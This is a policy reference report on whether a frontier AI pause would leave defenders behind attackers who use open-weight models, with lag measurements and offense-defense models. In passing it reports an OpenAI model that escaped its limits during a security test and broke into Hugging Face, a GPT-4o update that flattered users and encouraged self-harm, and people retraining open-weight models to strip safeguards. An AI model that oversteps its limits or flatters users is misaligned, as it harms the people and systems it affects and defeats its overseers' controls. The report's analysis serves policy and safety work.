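# The spread of offensive AI capability during a pause on frontier development

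## The argument and the terms it uses

Offensive AI capability is an AI model's ability to help someone do deliberate harm, mainly by breaking into computer systems and possibly by making biological weapons. The frontier is the set of most capable models that exist at a given time, released or not. A frontier pause is an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown in building models more capable than the current best. Supporters of a pause mainly fear that developers will lose control of what they build. Some critics respond that a pause would stop only the most advanced developers. They say attackers would keep collecting and improving the models already in circulation, and the people who defend banks, hospitals and software would lose their lead.

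Proposals for a pause differ in length and trigger. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten about a debate among forecasters and AI-risk activists, describes rough agreement on the core of a pause. Governments would ban models above some threshold of training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), monitor high-performance chips, and refuse chips to countries that did not join. Smaller models could go ahead, perhaps under a regulator like the one for medicines. The debaters disagreed about whether to stop for six months, for as long as the lead over rivals lasts, until a regulator exists, or for decades. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a conditional pause, in which a developer stops certain work each time a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop related work too. Proposals to slow down also count as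 pauses here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, asked for slower gains in capability without a halt to training.

None of these designs removes the models that people have already downloaded.

### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model only through its service, where it can monitor use and block it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it.

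Developers try to stop misuse with safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and banning accounts. Most of these are part of the service around the model, so a person who runs a downloaded copy leaves out the filters and has no account to ban. Refusal training is built into the weights, but post-training (further training of an existing model) can remove it at a small fraction of the cost of building a new model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough retraining will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model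 for weaknesses that similar closed models share, which is harder to do on a closed model because its provider can watch for it.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem of recall with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but every existing copy would have kept working.

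Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no central point from which to observe what they do, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Developers can look for abuse on comparable closed services and infer that open-weight models are misused in similar ways, or inspect the modified copies that people post publicly. These methods can reveal kinds of misuse, but they miss most private use. A shortage of recorded attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few take place.

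### The argument in steps

The argument depends on timing. In this report, the lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The head start is the time defenders have a capability before attackers can use it without safeguards. The two can differ if, for example, the lag is six months but a developer keeps its new model to itself for the first three, which leaves defenders a head start of only three months.

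1. Attackers already hold capable models.
2. Those models will keep spreading and improving during a frontier pause.
3. Defenders need something better than attackers have.
4. A frontier pause denies it to them.
5. So a frontier pause raises the risk of successful attacks.

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly theoretical, and premise 4 depends mostly on what a given proposal would forbid.

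The evidence on whether attackers have capable models includes tests of downloadable models, reports of real misuse, and studies of uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other tools available. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, relies on a test by the security startup Aisle. In April 2026 Anthropic showed that its closed model Claude Mythos could find serious software flaws and write exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. Aisle then ran eight cheap open-weight models on the relevant code, and all of them detected the flaw behind Mythos's best-known exploit, in the FreeBSD operating system. The test doesn't show that these models can match Mythos, because spotting a flaw in code already picked out is much easier than searching a whole operating system for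 it, and an attacker still has to build the exploit.

Having an offensive capability also does not determine how much damage follows. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) judged that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level. Lambert initially saw little public sign of new harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, and largely stood by that view after a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, though nervously.

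Premise 2 claims both that models will spread and that they will improve. Copies will certainly spread, but it is much less clear whether the models would improve while the frontier stands still. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, holds that people with downloaded weights can use a model but cannot improve it. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, in effect counters that attackers can remove the safety training and then train the model further for attack. Both may be right, since making a model better at one job falls far short of building a new frontier model. It would help to measure how much post-training adds to a fixed model, and how much recent open-weight progress came from distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

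The premise that defenders need *better* models than attackers seems the weakest, and some of the writers who care most about defenders give reasons to doubt it. R Street imagines a bank and an attacker with the same model, and says the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code directly. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more of the chips that run AI, and can check software before they release it. If this is correct, models as good as the attackers' would be enough, provided defenders get them early and use them.

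The patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and its reaching users, counts against this. An attacker can study the fix, work out which flaw it closes, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Data on how long fixes take to reach users, and how quickly models turn them into exploits, would test the premise directly. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily favors defenders. He gave biology as the worrying case, because a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while countermeasures take years to deploy. But if manufacturing and distribution cause most of that delay, giving defenders a better model would not shorten it much, so a pause would set them back little.

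The terms of a pause determine what it would deny defenders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Under such terms, defenders would keep the tools they have but forgo the next ones. Without training stronger models, developers could also widen trusted access, which limits a model's restricted abilities to vetted users such as security teams.

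### Who objects, and to what

Nora Belrose made an early case against a pause in the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries and rent hardware abroad. Belrose also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories elsewhere, and governments outside the pause to invest heavily while they had the chance. In this account, enforcement would get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper. These predictions are mainly about who builds the next frontier model. They do not include hackers with downloaded weights, but they do support the premise that capability would keep improving somewhere.

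In the summer of 2026, the Washington Free Beacon's opinion piece *The Perils of Pausing AI* made a version of the argument about attackers. It opposes both an AI treaty modeled on nuclear nonproliferation and the pause that Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded from three American developers. It maintains that "pausers" are already too late, because Chinese hackers have used a hacking system built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. It also argues that no sane leader would give up advanced security tools when attacks are so common, and that an American pause would let other countries pull ahead when Americans ought to be first to find and fix flaws. The Taiwan case is decent evidence that attackers have working tools, but not that a stronger American model would have protected those websites. Anang Mittal's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*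 objects on different grounds, arguing that Americans would use just as much AI during a pause, but more of it would be Chinese.

Several other authors sound as if they are making the same case, but they object to restrictions on *access*. Saxe, for example, argues that attackers already have open-weight models a few months behind the best, and are unlikely to rely on closed ones, where dedicated teams watch for them and block them. Saxe therefore wants developers to offer their strongest security abilities widely, with monitoring, and American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Saxe also insists that no crisis has arrived and that AI has so far mostly improved attackers' existing tactics. That last point is in tension with the case against a pause, because if capable models have helped attackers only modestly, defenders lose less when their own lead shrinks.

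Brian Williamson, a consultant writing in the online journal of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, tells policymakers to assume that sophisticated attackers will get capable models whatever the rules. He argues that restrictions might delay these attackers but might also leave defenders worse off. His example is an OpenAI model that escaped its limits during a security test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use commercial frontier models to investigate the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. The example is a good argument against clumsy safeguards, but it gives little support to the idea that defenders must have the newest model, since an open-weight one was enough for this investigation.

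R Street criticizes Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave Mythos first to about 50 organizations and later to about 200. Smaller defenders had to wait, while attackers could use open-weight models with competing abilities. R Street takes the existence of powerful models for granted and thinks the debate should be about who gets them first. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money from repairing weak infrastructure.

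Restricting access keeps some defenders from using a model that already exists, while a pause keeps a future model from everybody, including the people who would have copied it. Someone could consistently believe that nobody should build anything stronger than Mythos and that every hospital should have Mythos tomorrow. Conversely, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), while Anthropic has limited who may use Mythos. People can support such limits without believing that the capability can stay secret. Just Security expects capabilities like Mythos's to become more widely available in any case, and describes Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program as ways to give defenders a head start.

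### The counterclaim

The simple reply to the argument is that a frontier pause also limits what attackers can copy and gives defenders time. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot give them equal or superior models. If that holds generally, followers can get close to the last frontier model by copying once the leaders stop, but must make any further progress on their own. Meanwhile, defenders keep fixing flaws with the models they already have. R Street is on the other side of this debate, but its point that defenders can close a flaw permanently, while attackers can only exploit it, supports this reply. If attackers' skill stays fixed, those repairs should add up, although new software will keep bringing new flaws.

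The critics are mostly talking about the gap between the two sides' models, while the reply is mostly about how strong the attackers' models get. If the lag is six months, roughly Alexander's figure, then without a pause defenders stay six months ahead while attackers receive ever stronger models. With a two-year pause, and open-weight developers catching up at their usual speed, attackers match the defenders' models after about six months and the two sides remain equal for the other eighteen. Those eighteen months should be tolerable to anyone who accepts R Street's story about the bank, but not to anyone who thinks the patch gap decides most contests. Alexander's 2023 essay gives a related rule for countries, which is that if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should pause for just under two years.

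The reply also depends on who takes part in the pause. A pause that binds only American companies limits what others can copy from them, but not what others can train themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers worry a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, since open-weight models there are closing the gap.

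## What theory predicts when the frontier stops and open releases continue

A frontier pause holds back the leading developers, but older capabilities keep getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost to chips that do more calculation per dollar and algorithms that need less calculation to reach the same result. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

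Cheaper training has two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before (the performance effect). In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a large developer is the first to build a model with some new capability. A mid-sized company does so later and an individual later still, but by then the large developer has a stronger model. If the capability is dangerous, the developer may be able to use the stronger model to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

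A pause stops the performance effect for the developers it binds, but the access effect continues unless the pause also covers work on chips and algorithms. The closest equivalent in the paper's model is a performance ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders at that task have almost no room to improve and everyone else can catch up. Unlike a real ceiling, a pause doesn't limit every developer. Those outside the agreement still get the performance effect and could in time pass the level at which the frontier stopped.

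In a brief discussion of coordinated pauses, Pilz and colleagues expect a pause to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. They warn that a long pause would gradually let more actors build dangerous models. Preventing that might take global coordination and strict oversight of computing power, and they doubt that even these measures would fully control the spread.

Catching up could take a long time for anyone who trains a model from scratch. In the cited data, the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for a given image recognition result halved every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of training a given model about every six and a half months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's budget would have to wait about 22 months to afford to train the frozen frontier model. This estimate is rough because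 the figures are old and come partly from image recognition, but it suggests that cheaper training is not the main way attackers would catch up during a short pause. Using someone else's published weights would let them skip the training cost.

The access effect might also slow during a pause. Leading developers make many of the algorithmic advances and now publish few of them, so the advances spread through leaks, parallel discovery and staff who change employers. If a pause stopped their research, there would be fewer new advances to spread.

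### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two possible policy targets. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable AI at the time, which gets more expensive to reach each year. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid, which gets cheaper to reach each year. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

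Much of the disagreement about pausing arises because a pause targets the frontier, while the attackers in the argument against it need only a fixed level of capability. Toner says that the misuse argument does not apply to frontier targets or to the risk of AI takeover. The argument therefore isn't a case against a pause, but it does imply that a pause would be a poor way to keep today's hacking ability from criminals.

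Toner's alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers cannot yet do it. Some of the suggested measures use frontier models to build security tools. Many need no AI, such as teaching utilities about the attacks they will face, planning for recovery, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Forecasting matters for a pause because a good forecast lets some of the work begin before anyone has the model.

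Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. One danger Toner lists is a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A pause on training larger models would not rule that out, since attackers could apply the technique to weights they already have.

### When both sides have the same model

Some months into a pause, attackers and defenders may hold equally good models. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides' efforts grow together. Their model of cyberattack deals with zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D. On average the attacker ends up with this many usable flaws:

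A × (N − D) / N

If a system has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable ones. That rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 if each finds eight and to zero if each finds all ten. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws when each has found only a few. Later it helps the defender, because few flaws are left unfixed.

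During a pause, both sides keep moving along this curve toward the end where the defender wins, because people can keep searching with the same model for longer and on more chips. A stronger model would presumably find flaws that the old one missed, which would put both sides back near the start of the curve with a new set of flaws. A head start is valuable at that stage. If the defender has fixed eight of ten new flaws by the time the attacker finds two, the attacker has an expected 0.4 usable flaws, compared with 1.6 if the defender had fixed only two.

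Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders gain if automated tools tend to find the same flaws as each other. Two people running the same model would probably find many of the same flaws. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, which is false of almost any software in use. The pattern also doesn't hold for every weapon. In their missile example, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the expected hits, because each interceptor may miss and nobody can build a solid wall of them. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

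Two later papers qualify the optimistic end of the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the result assumes organizations invest in defense, which technically advanced companies do and many others may not. In the model from *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers can reduce the value of a defender's AI, so each extra unit of the attacker's investment can achieve more as the defender deploys more AI. A defender's initial advantage can therefore shrink as it spends more.

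Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present the theory most favorable to critics of a pause in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They model a race between a defender and an attacker over individual software flaws, played in weekly rounds. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from the patch once it ships. A developer decides when each side gets a new model. They set the success rate of each step by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate it from test results for five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview.

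When both sides always had the same AI model, moving from GPT-4o to Mythos made attacks about a quarter more frequent but barely reduced the defender's losses, from 13.8 to 13.2, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks through an unpatched flaw. When the defender had Mythos and the attacker was one generation behind, losses fell to 9.5. In this theoretical model, the defender therefore benefits from having better AI than the attacker, but hardly at all from both sides having better AI.

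A pause that keeps attackers and defenders on an older model leaves defenders only slightly worse off than giving both the new one, but much worse off than giving it to defenders first. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best head start was an estimated 24 weeks with two flaws in play and 12 weeks with one. Landolt and colleagues caution that the conversion to calendar time is approximate, and the answer also depends on an assumed penalty for delaying the release. Each run of their model covers only one release. If nobody released anything stronger, no new race would begin except over flaws in new software, and their model doesn't count this benefit of a pause.

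Landolt and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Garfinkel and Dafoe's because the two models measure different things. Garfinkel and Dafoe track which flaws each side has found and treat a flaw as harmless once both have found it. Landolt and colleagues count the weeks before a fix reaches users, when a flaw known to both sides is still dangerous. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is the better guide when patches reach users quickly.

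### A model of the lag and the head start

The following model is this reference's own illustration and uses round numbers. Open models lag closed ones by six months, close to the six to seven months Alexander Barry measured for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Defenders get each new closed model at once and need nine months to harden against its capabilities, which means finding the flaws it could exploit, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. The nine months is an assumption. Exposure is the time when attackers have a capability that defenders have not finished hardening against.

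Without a pause, attackers get each new level of capability six months after defenders do, and defenders finish dealing with it three months after that, so each level brings three months of exposure. Because progress is continuous, attackers always have some capability that defenders haven't dealt with yet. This backlog, measured in months of normal frontier progress, stays at three months without a pause.

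Now suppose a 12-month pause begins at month 0.

In case (a), open-weight developers can only copy, so they stop when they reach the frozen frontier at month 6. Defenders finish hardening against that level at month 9, and exposure ends. It resumes at month 18, because the pause ends at month 12 and the next closed models take another six months to reach attackers. The quiet period therefore lasts nine months. Under these assumptions, any pause longer than three months produces some quiet period.

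In case (b), open-weight developers keep advancing at full speed, even with nobody to copy, and pass the frozen frontier at month 6. Each level beyond it reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, when someone publishes the weights, so exposure is the full nine months. Attackers get each of these levels on the same date they would have without a pause, while defenders get it later than they would have.

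In case (c), open-weight developers copy at the usual speed until they reach the frozen frontier, then advance at half speed. Each new level still brings nine months of exposure because defenders have no head start, but new levels arrive half as often.

| | Exposure for each new level | Backlog at month 6 | At month 9 | At month 12 | At month 15, if the pause continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
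| No pause | 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (a) Copying only | No new levels | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Full speed | 9 months | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| (c) Half speed | 9 months | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

At half speed, the backlog during a 12-month pause is never larger than it would have been without one. The harm comes after the pause, because defenders began work on the newest levels only when attackers did. The backlog therefore keeps growing until month 15, even if the leaders restart on time.

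If the pause lasts long enough, the defenders' backlog settles at nine months multiplied by the speed at which open-weight developers advance alone, measured as a fraction of their normal speed. At a third of normal speed, the backlog equals the usual three months. A slower pace eventually leaves defenders with a smaller backlog than they have now, and a faster pace with a larger one. Full speed is a demanding assumption, because it would put open-weight developers six months ahead of the former leaders by month 12.

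The threshold also falls as defenders get faster. If hardening takes two years instead of nine months, each level brings 18 months of exposure without a pause and at most 24 with one. The six-month head start covers only a quarter of the hardening time, so the followers would have to advance at more than three-quarters of normal speed before a long pause enlarged the backlog. If hardening takes five months, defenders have no exposure without a pause, and any unaided progress by the followers creates some. Quick defenders have the most to lose from a pause because they would use the six months' warning. A hospital that takes two years to replace its software gets little from the head start.

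Real dates are less predictable than these. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats them as random and derives the chance that selected defenders finish deploying protection before attackers obtain an equivalent model and before the public release. With an average of nine months for deployment, a public release after six months, and Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers, that chance is about 40%. Some defenders would therefore finish in time, whereas the simple model predicts that none would. In Commey's own example of a bad case, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year head start then works 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better.

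### More attackers, and threats that need a stronger model

In the model, attackers are a single group who all get a capability on the same day. In reality, an AI model gets cheaper to run and adapt, and more people can use it each month. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers, who can often steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who mostly wait for something cheap and easy. An open release adds little to what sophisticated attackers can do if they already have an equivalent, but it gives opportunistic attackers almost all of their capability.

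When the number of capable attackers is growing, harm rises faster than the length of exposure. Suppose the number doubles every six months after an open release. Nine months of exposure then contains about 4.4 times as much attacking time as three months, compared with three times as much if the number stayed constant. The table therefore understates the harm in case (b). In case (a), most flaws are fixed before the new attackers arrive. Organizations that never install the fixes remain exposed, but they would face the same number of attackers without a pause.

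A larger number of attackers may still be manageable. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models layers of defense, each of which an attacker must get past before being detected. In this model, detecting attacks slightly faster relative to the speed of attack offsets an exponential increase in their number. Defenders can also deliberately slow attacks down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. They could make changes like these during a pause, using the models they already have.

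The second complication weakens the reassuring case more. The analysis so far assumes that defenders need only time, but some threats might be impossible to counter without a model stronger than the attackers'. Suppose that hardening against a given capability level requires a model three months more advanced. Without a pause, defenders get that model at month 3 and finish hardening nine months later, at month 12. Attackers reach the original level at month 6, so exposure lasts six months. In case (a), where that level is the frozen frontier itself, attackers still reach it at month 6, but defenders don't get the model they need until month 15, three months after the pause ends, and they finish at month 24. Exposure then lasts 18 months, so the pause has added its full length even though open-weight developers made no progress of their own.

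This affects only the capability gained in the last three months before the pause, because for anything older the stronger model already exists. But the models from those three months are the strongest that attackers hold.

It is uncertain how many threats are like this. Toner thinks that using frontier models against weaker ones can partly work in some cases, and treats it as one part of adaptation. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders who have lost their edge in quality could still run more copies of a model, or faster ones. A pause on training would leave them the chips to do so. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, and considers this more important than a few months' lead in research. More copies should help with jobs like searching code for flaws.

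A stronger model could also shorten the nine months, even if it isn't strictly necessary. In simulations by Landolt and colleagues, the defender's success at writing and testing patches affected the outcome more than any of the attacker's skills. A pause would forgo improvements in writing and testing patches. It would make less difference to the time users take to install them, which Landolt and colleagues set at about nine weeks regardless of the defender's model.

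### When the worry holds

A longer pause does no harm if followers can only copy and defenders need only time, because it just extends the quiet period. Length matters once open-weight developers can advance on their own. If they advance at full speed, defenders lose a month of head start for each month of pause, so a three-month pause raises exposure from three months to six, and a pause as long as the lag removes the head start altogether. The critics' case is weak if they show only that a pause would outlast the lag, since any pause of more than about half a year would do that. They also need to show that followers would keep advancing at a fair speed, which with these numbers means a third of the normal rate for a long pause.

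The same worry also arises if defenders need superior models, even when the followers make no progress. This applies only to threats that a stronger model would solve. Pilz and colleagues suspect that some biological threats are different, since even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. If so, a pause would do little to slow work on cures, just as it would do little when manufacturing is the bottleneck for a countermeasure.

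## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The six-month lag in the model above is a round number. Published measurements range from about three to ten months, depending on what researchers test and how they count.

The basic way to calculate the lag is to find the earliest closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model on the same tests, then count the time between their release dates. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on September 12, 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight R1, which matched several of o1-preview's scores, on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

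In most cases the lag is harder to measure, because closed models improve in jumps and an open-weight model often scores between two of them. In the data behind a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Its lag is more than eight months counting from GPT-5, or five counting from Gemini 3 Pro. The scores are also uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 was 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days later.

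The lag also depends on when it is measured. Measuring it on the day an open-weight model is released shows open models at their best, because closed models may improve before the next open release. Epoch AI's May estimate instead averages the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Each day's lag is counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This gives a shorter lag than counting from the first closed model to reach that level. If a closed model holds the record for three months, this choice can shorten the lag by up to three months.

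### General capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale. Individual lags varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

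In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months. It used a generous rule that counts an open model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the test data. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The rise from three months in the October estimate to four in May is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the October figure averages over levels of capability and the May figure averages over days.

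The choice of tests can make an even bigger difference. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests, whose questions are unpublished, and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models harder for public benchmarks, or let test questions get into the training data. The gap on private tests may be somewhat overstated, because some closed developers had seen parts of those tests and outside hosting companies sometimes run open models with small faults that lower their scores.

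The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar contrast in GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests differ in difficulty as well as secrecy, so training to the test may explain only part of the contrast. Still, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

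The lag barely shows on easy tests. On CAISI's three sets of high school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 came within three points of Claude Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring models from different periods on one fixed set of benchmarks.

Forecasts of when open models will catch up have the same weakness. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When December 3 came, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed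 frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

### Hacking ability

An open-weight model can be close to the frontier in general but much further behind at hacking, sometimes because its developer deliberately limited that ability. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, advertises the model's coding, 3D modeling and financial research. The company said in October 2026 that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The 93-day figure is therefore a poor estimate of how far this model trails at hacking.

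The most detailed cyber comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI used two kinds of test, the first of which was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners and eight suited experts. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

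The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must plan and carry out the rest alone. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and recorded the average number of steps it completed.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
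|---|---|---|
| Match on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Match on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of a full-length network run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Same run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | About $85 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

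AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

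The costs are based on developers' advertised prices, and an attacker's could differ. At those prices, one Opus run costs as much as about 71 runs of V4-Pro. A cheap model that sometimes succeeds may therefore be more useful to an attacker than its average score suggests, at least where failed attempts go unnoticed.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber, using different tests. One was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code and measures how powerful an exploit it can build from each. The other was a set of practice hacking puzzles. CAISI combined the results using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. Agreement between two government institutes makes the four-month figure for this model more credible, although the network test still suggests a longer lag.

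An earlier estimate falls within AISI's range. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026) rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long human experts need. It estimates that GLM-5, released in February 2026, trails the closed frontier by 5.7 months on this measure.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. The two institutes' joint evaluation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best closed models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models reached the most serious level, where an exploit lets the attacker run any code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

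On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. Because it made only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Even so, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access and told it to attack.

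The joint evaluation doesn't convert these results into a lag. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the others because it comes from ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 has strong general scores but is weaker at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block the most advanced offensive answers that a copier would need.

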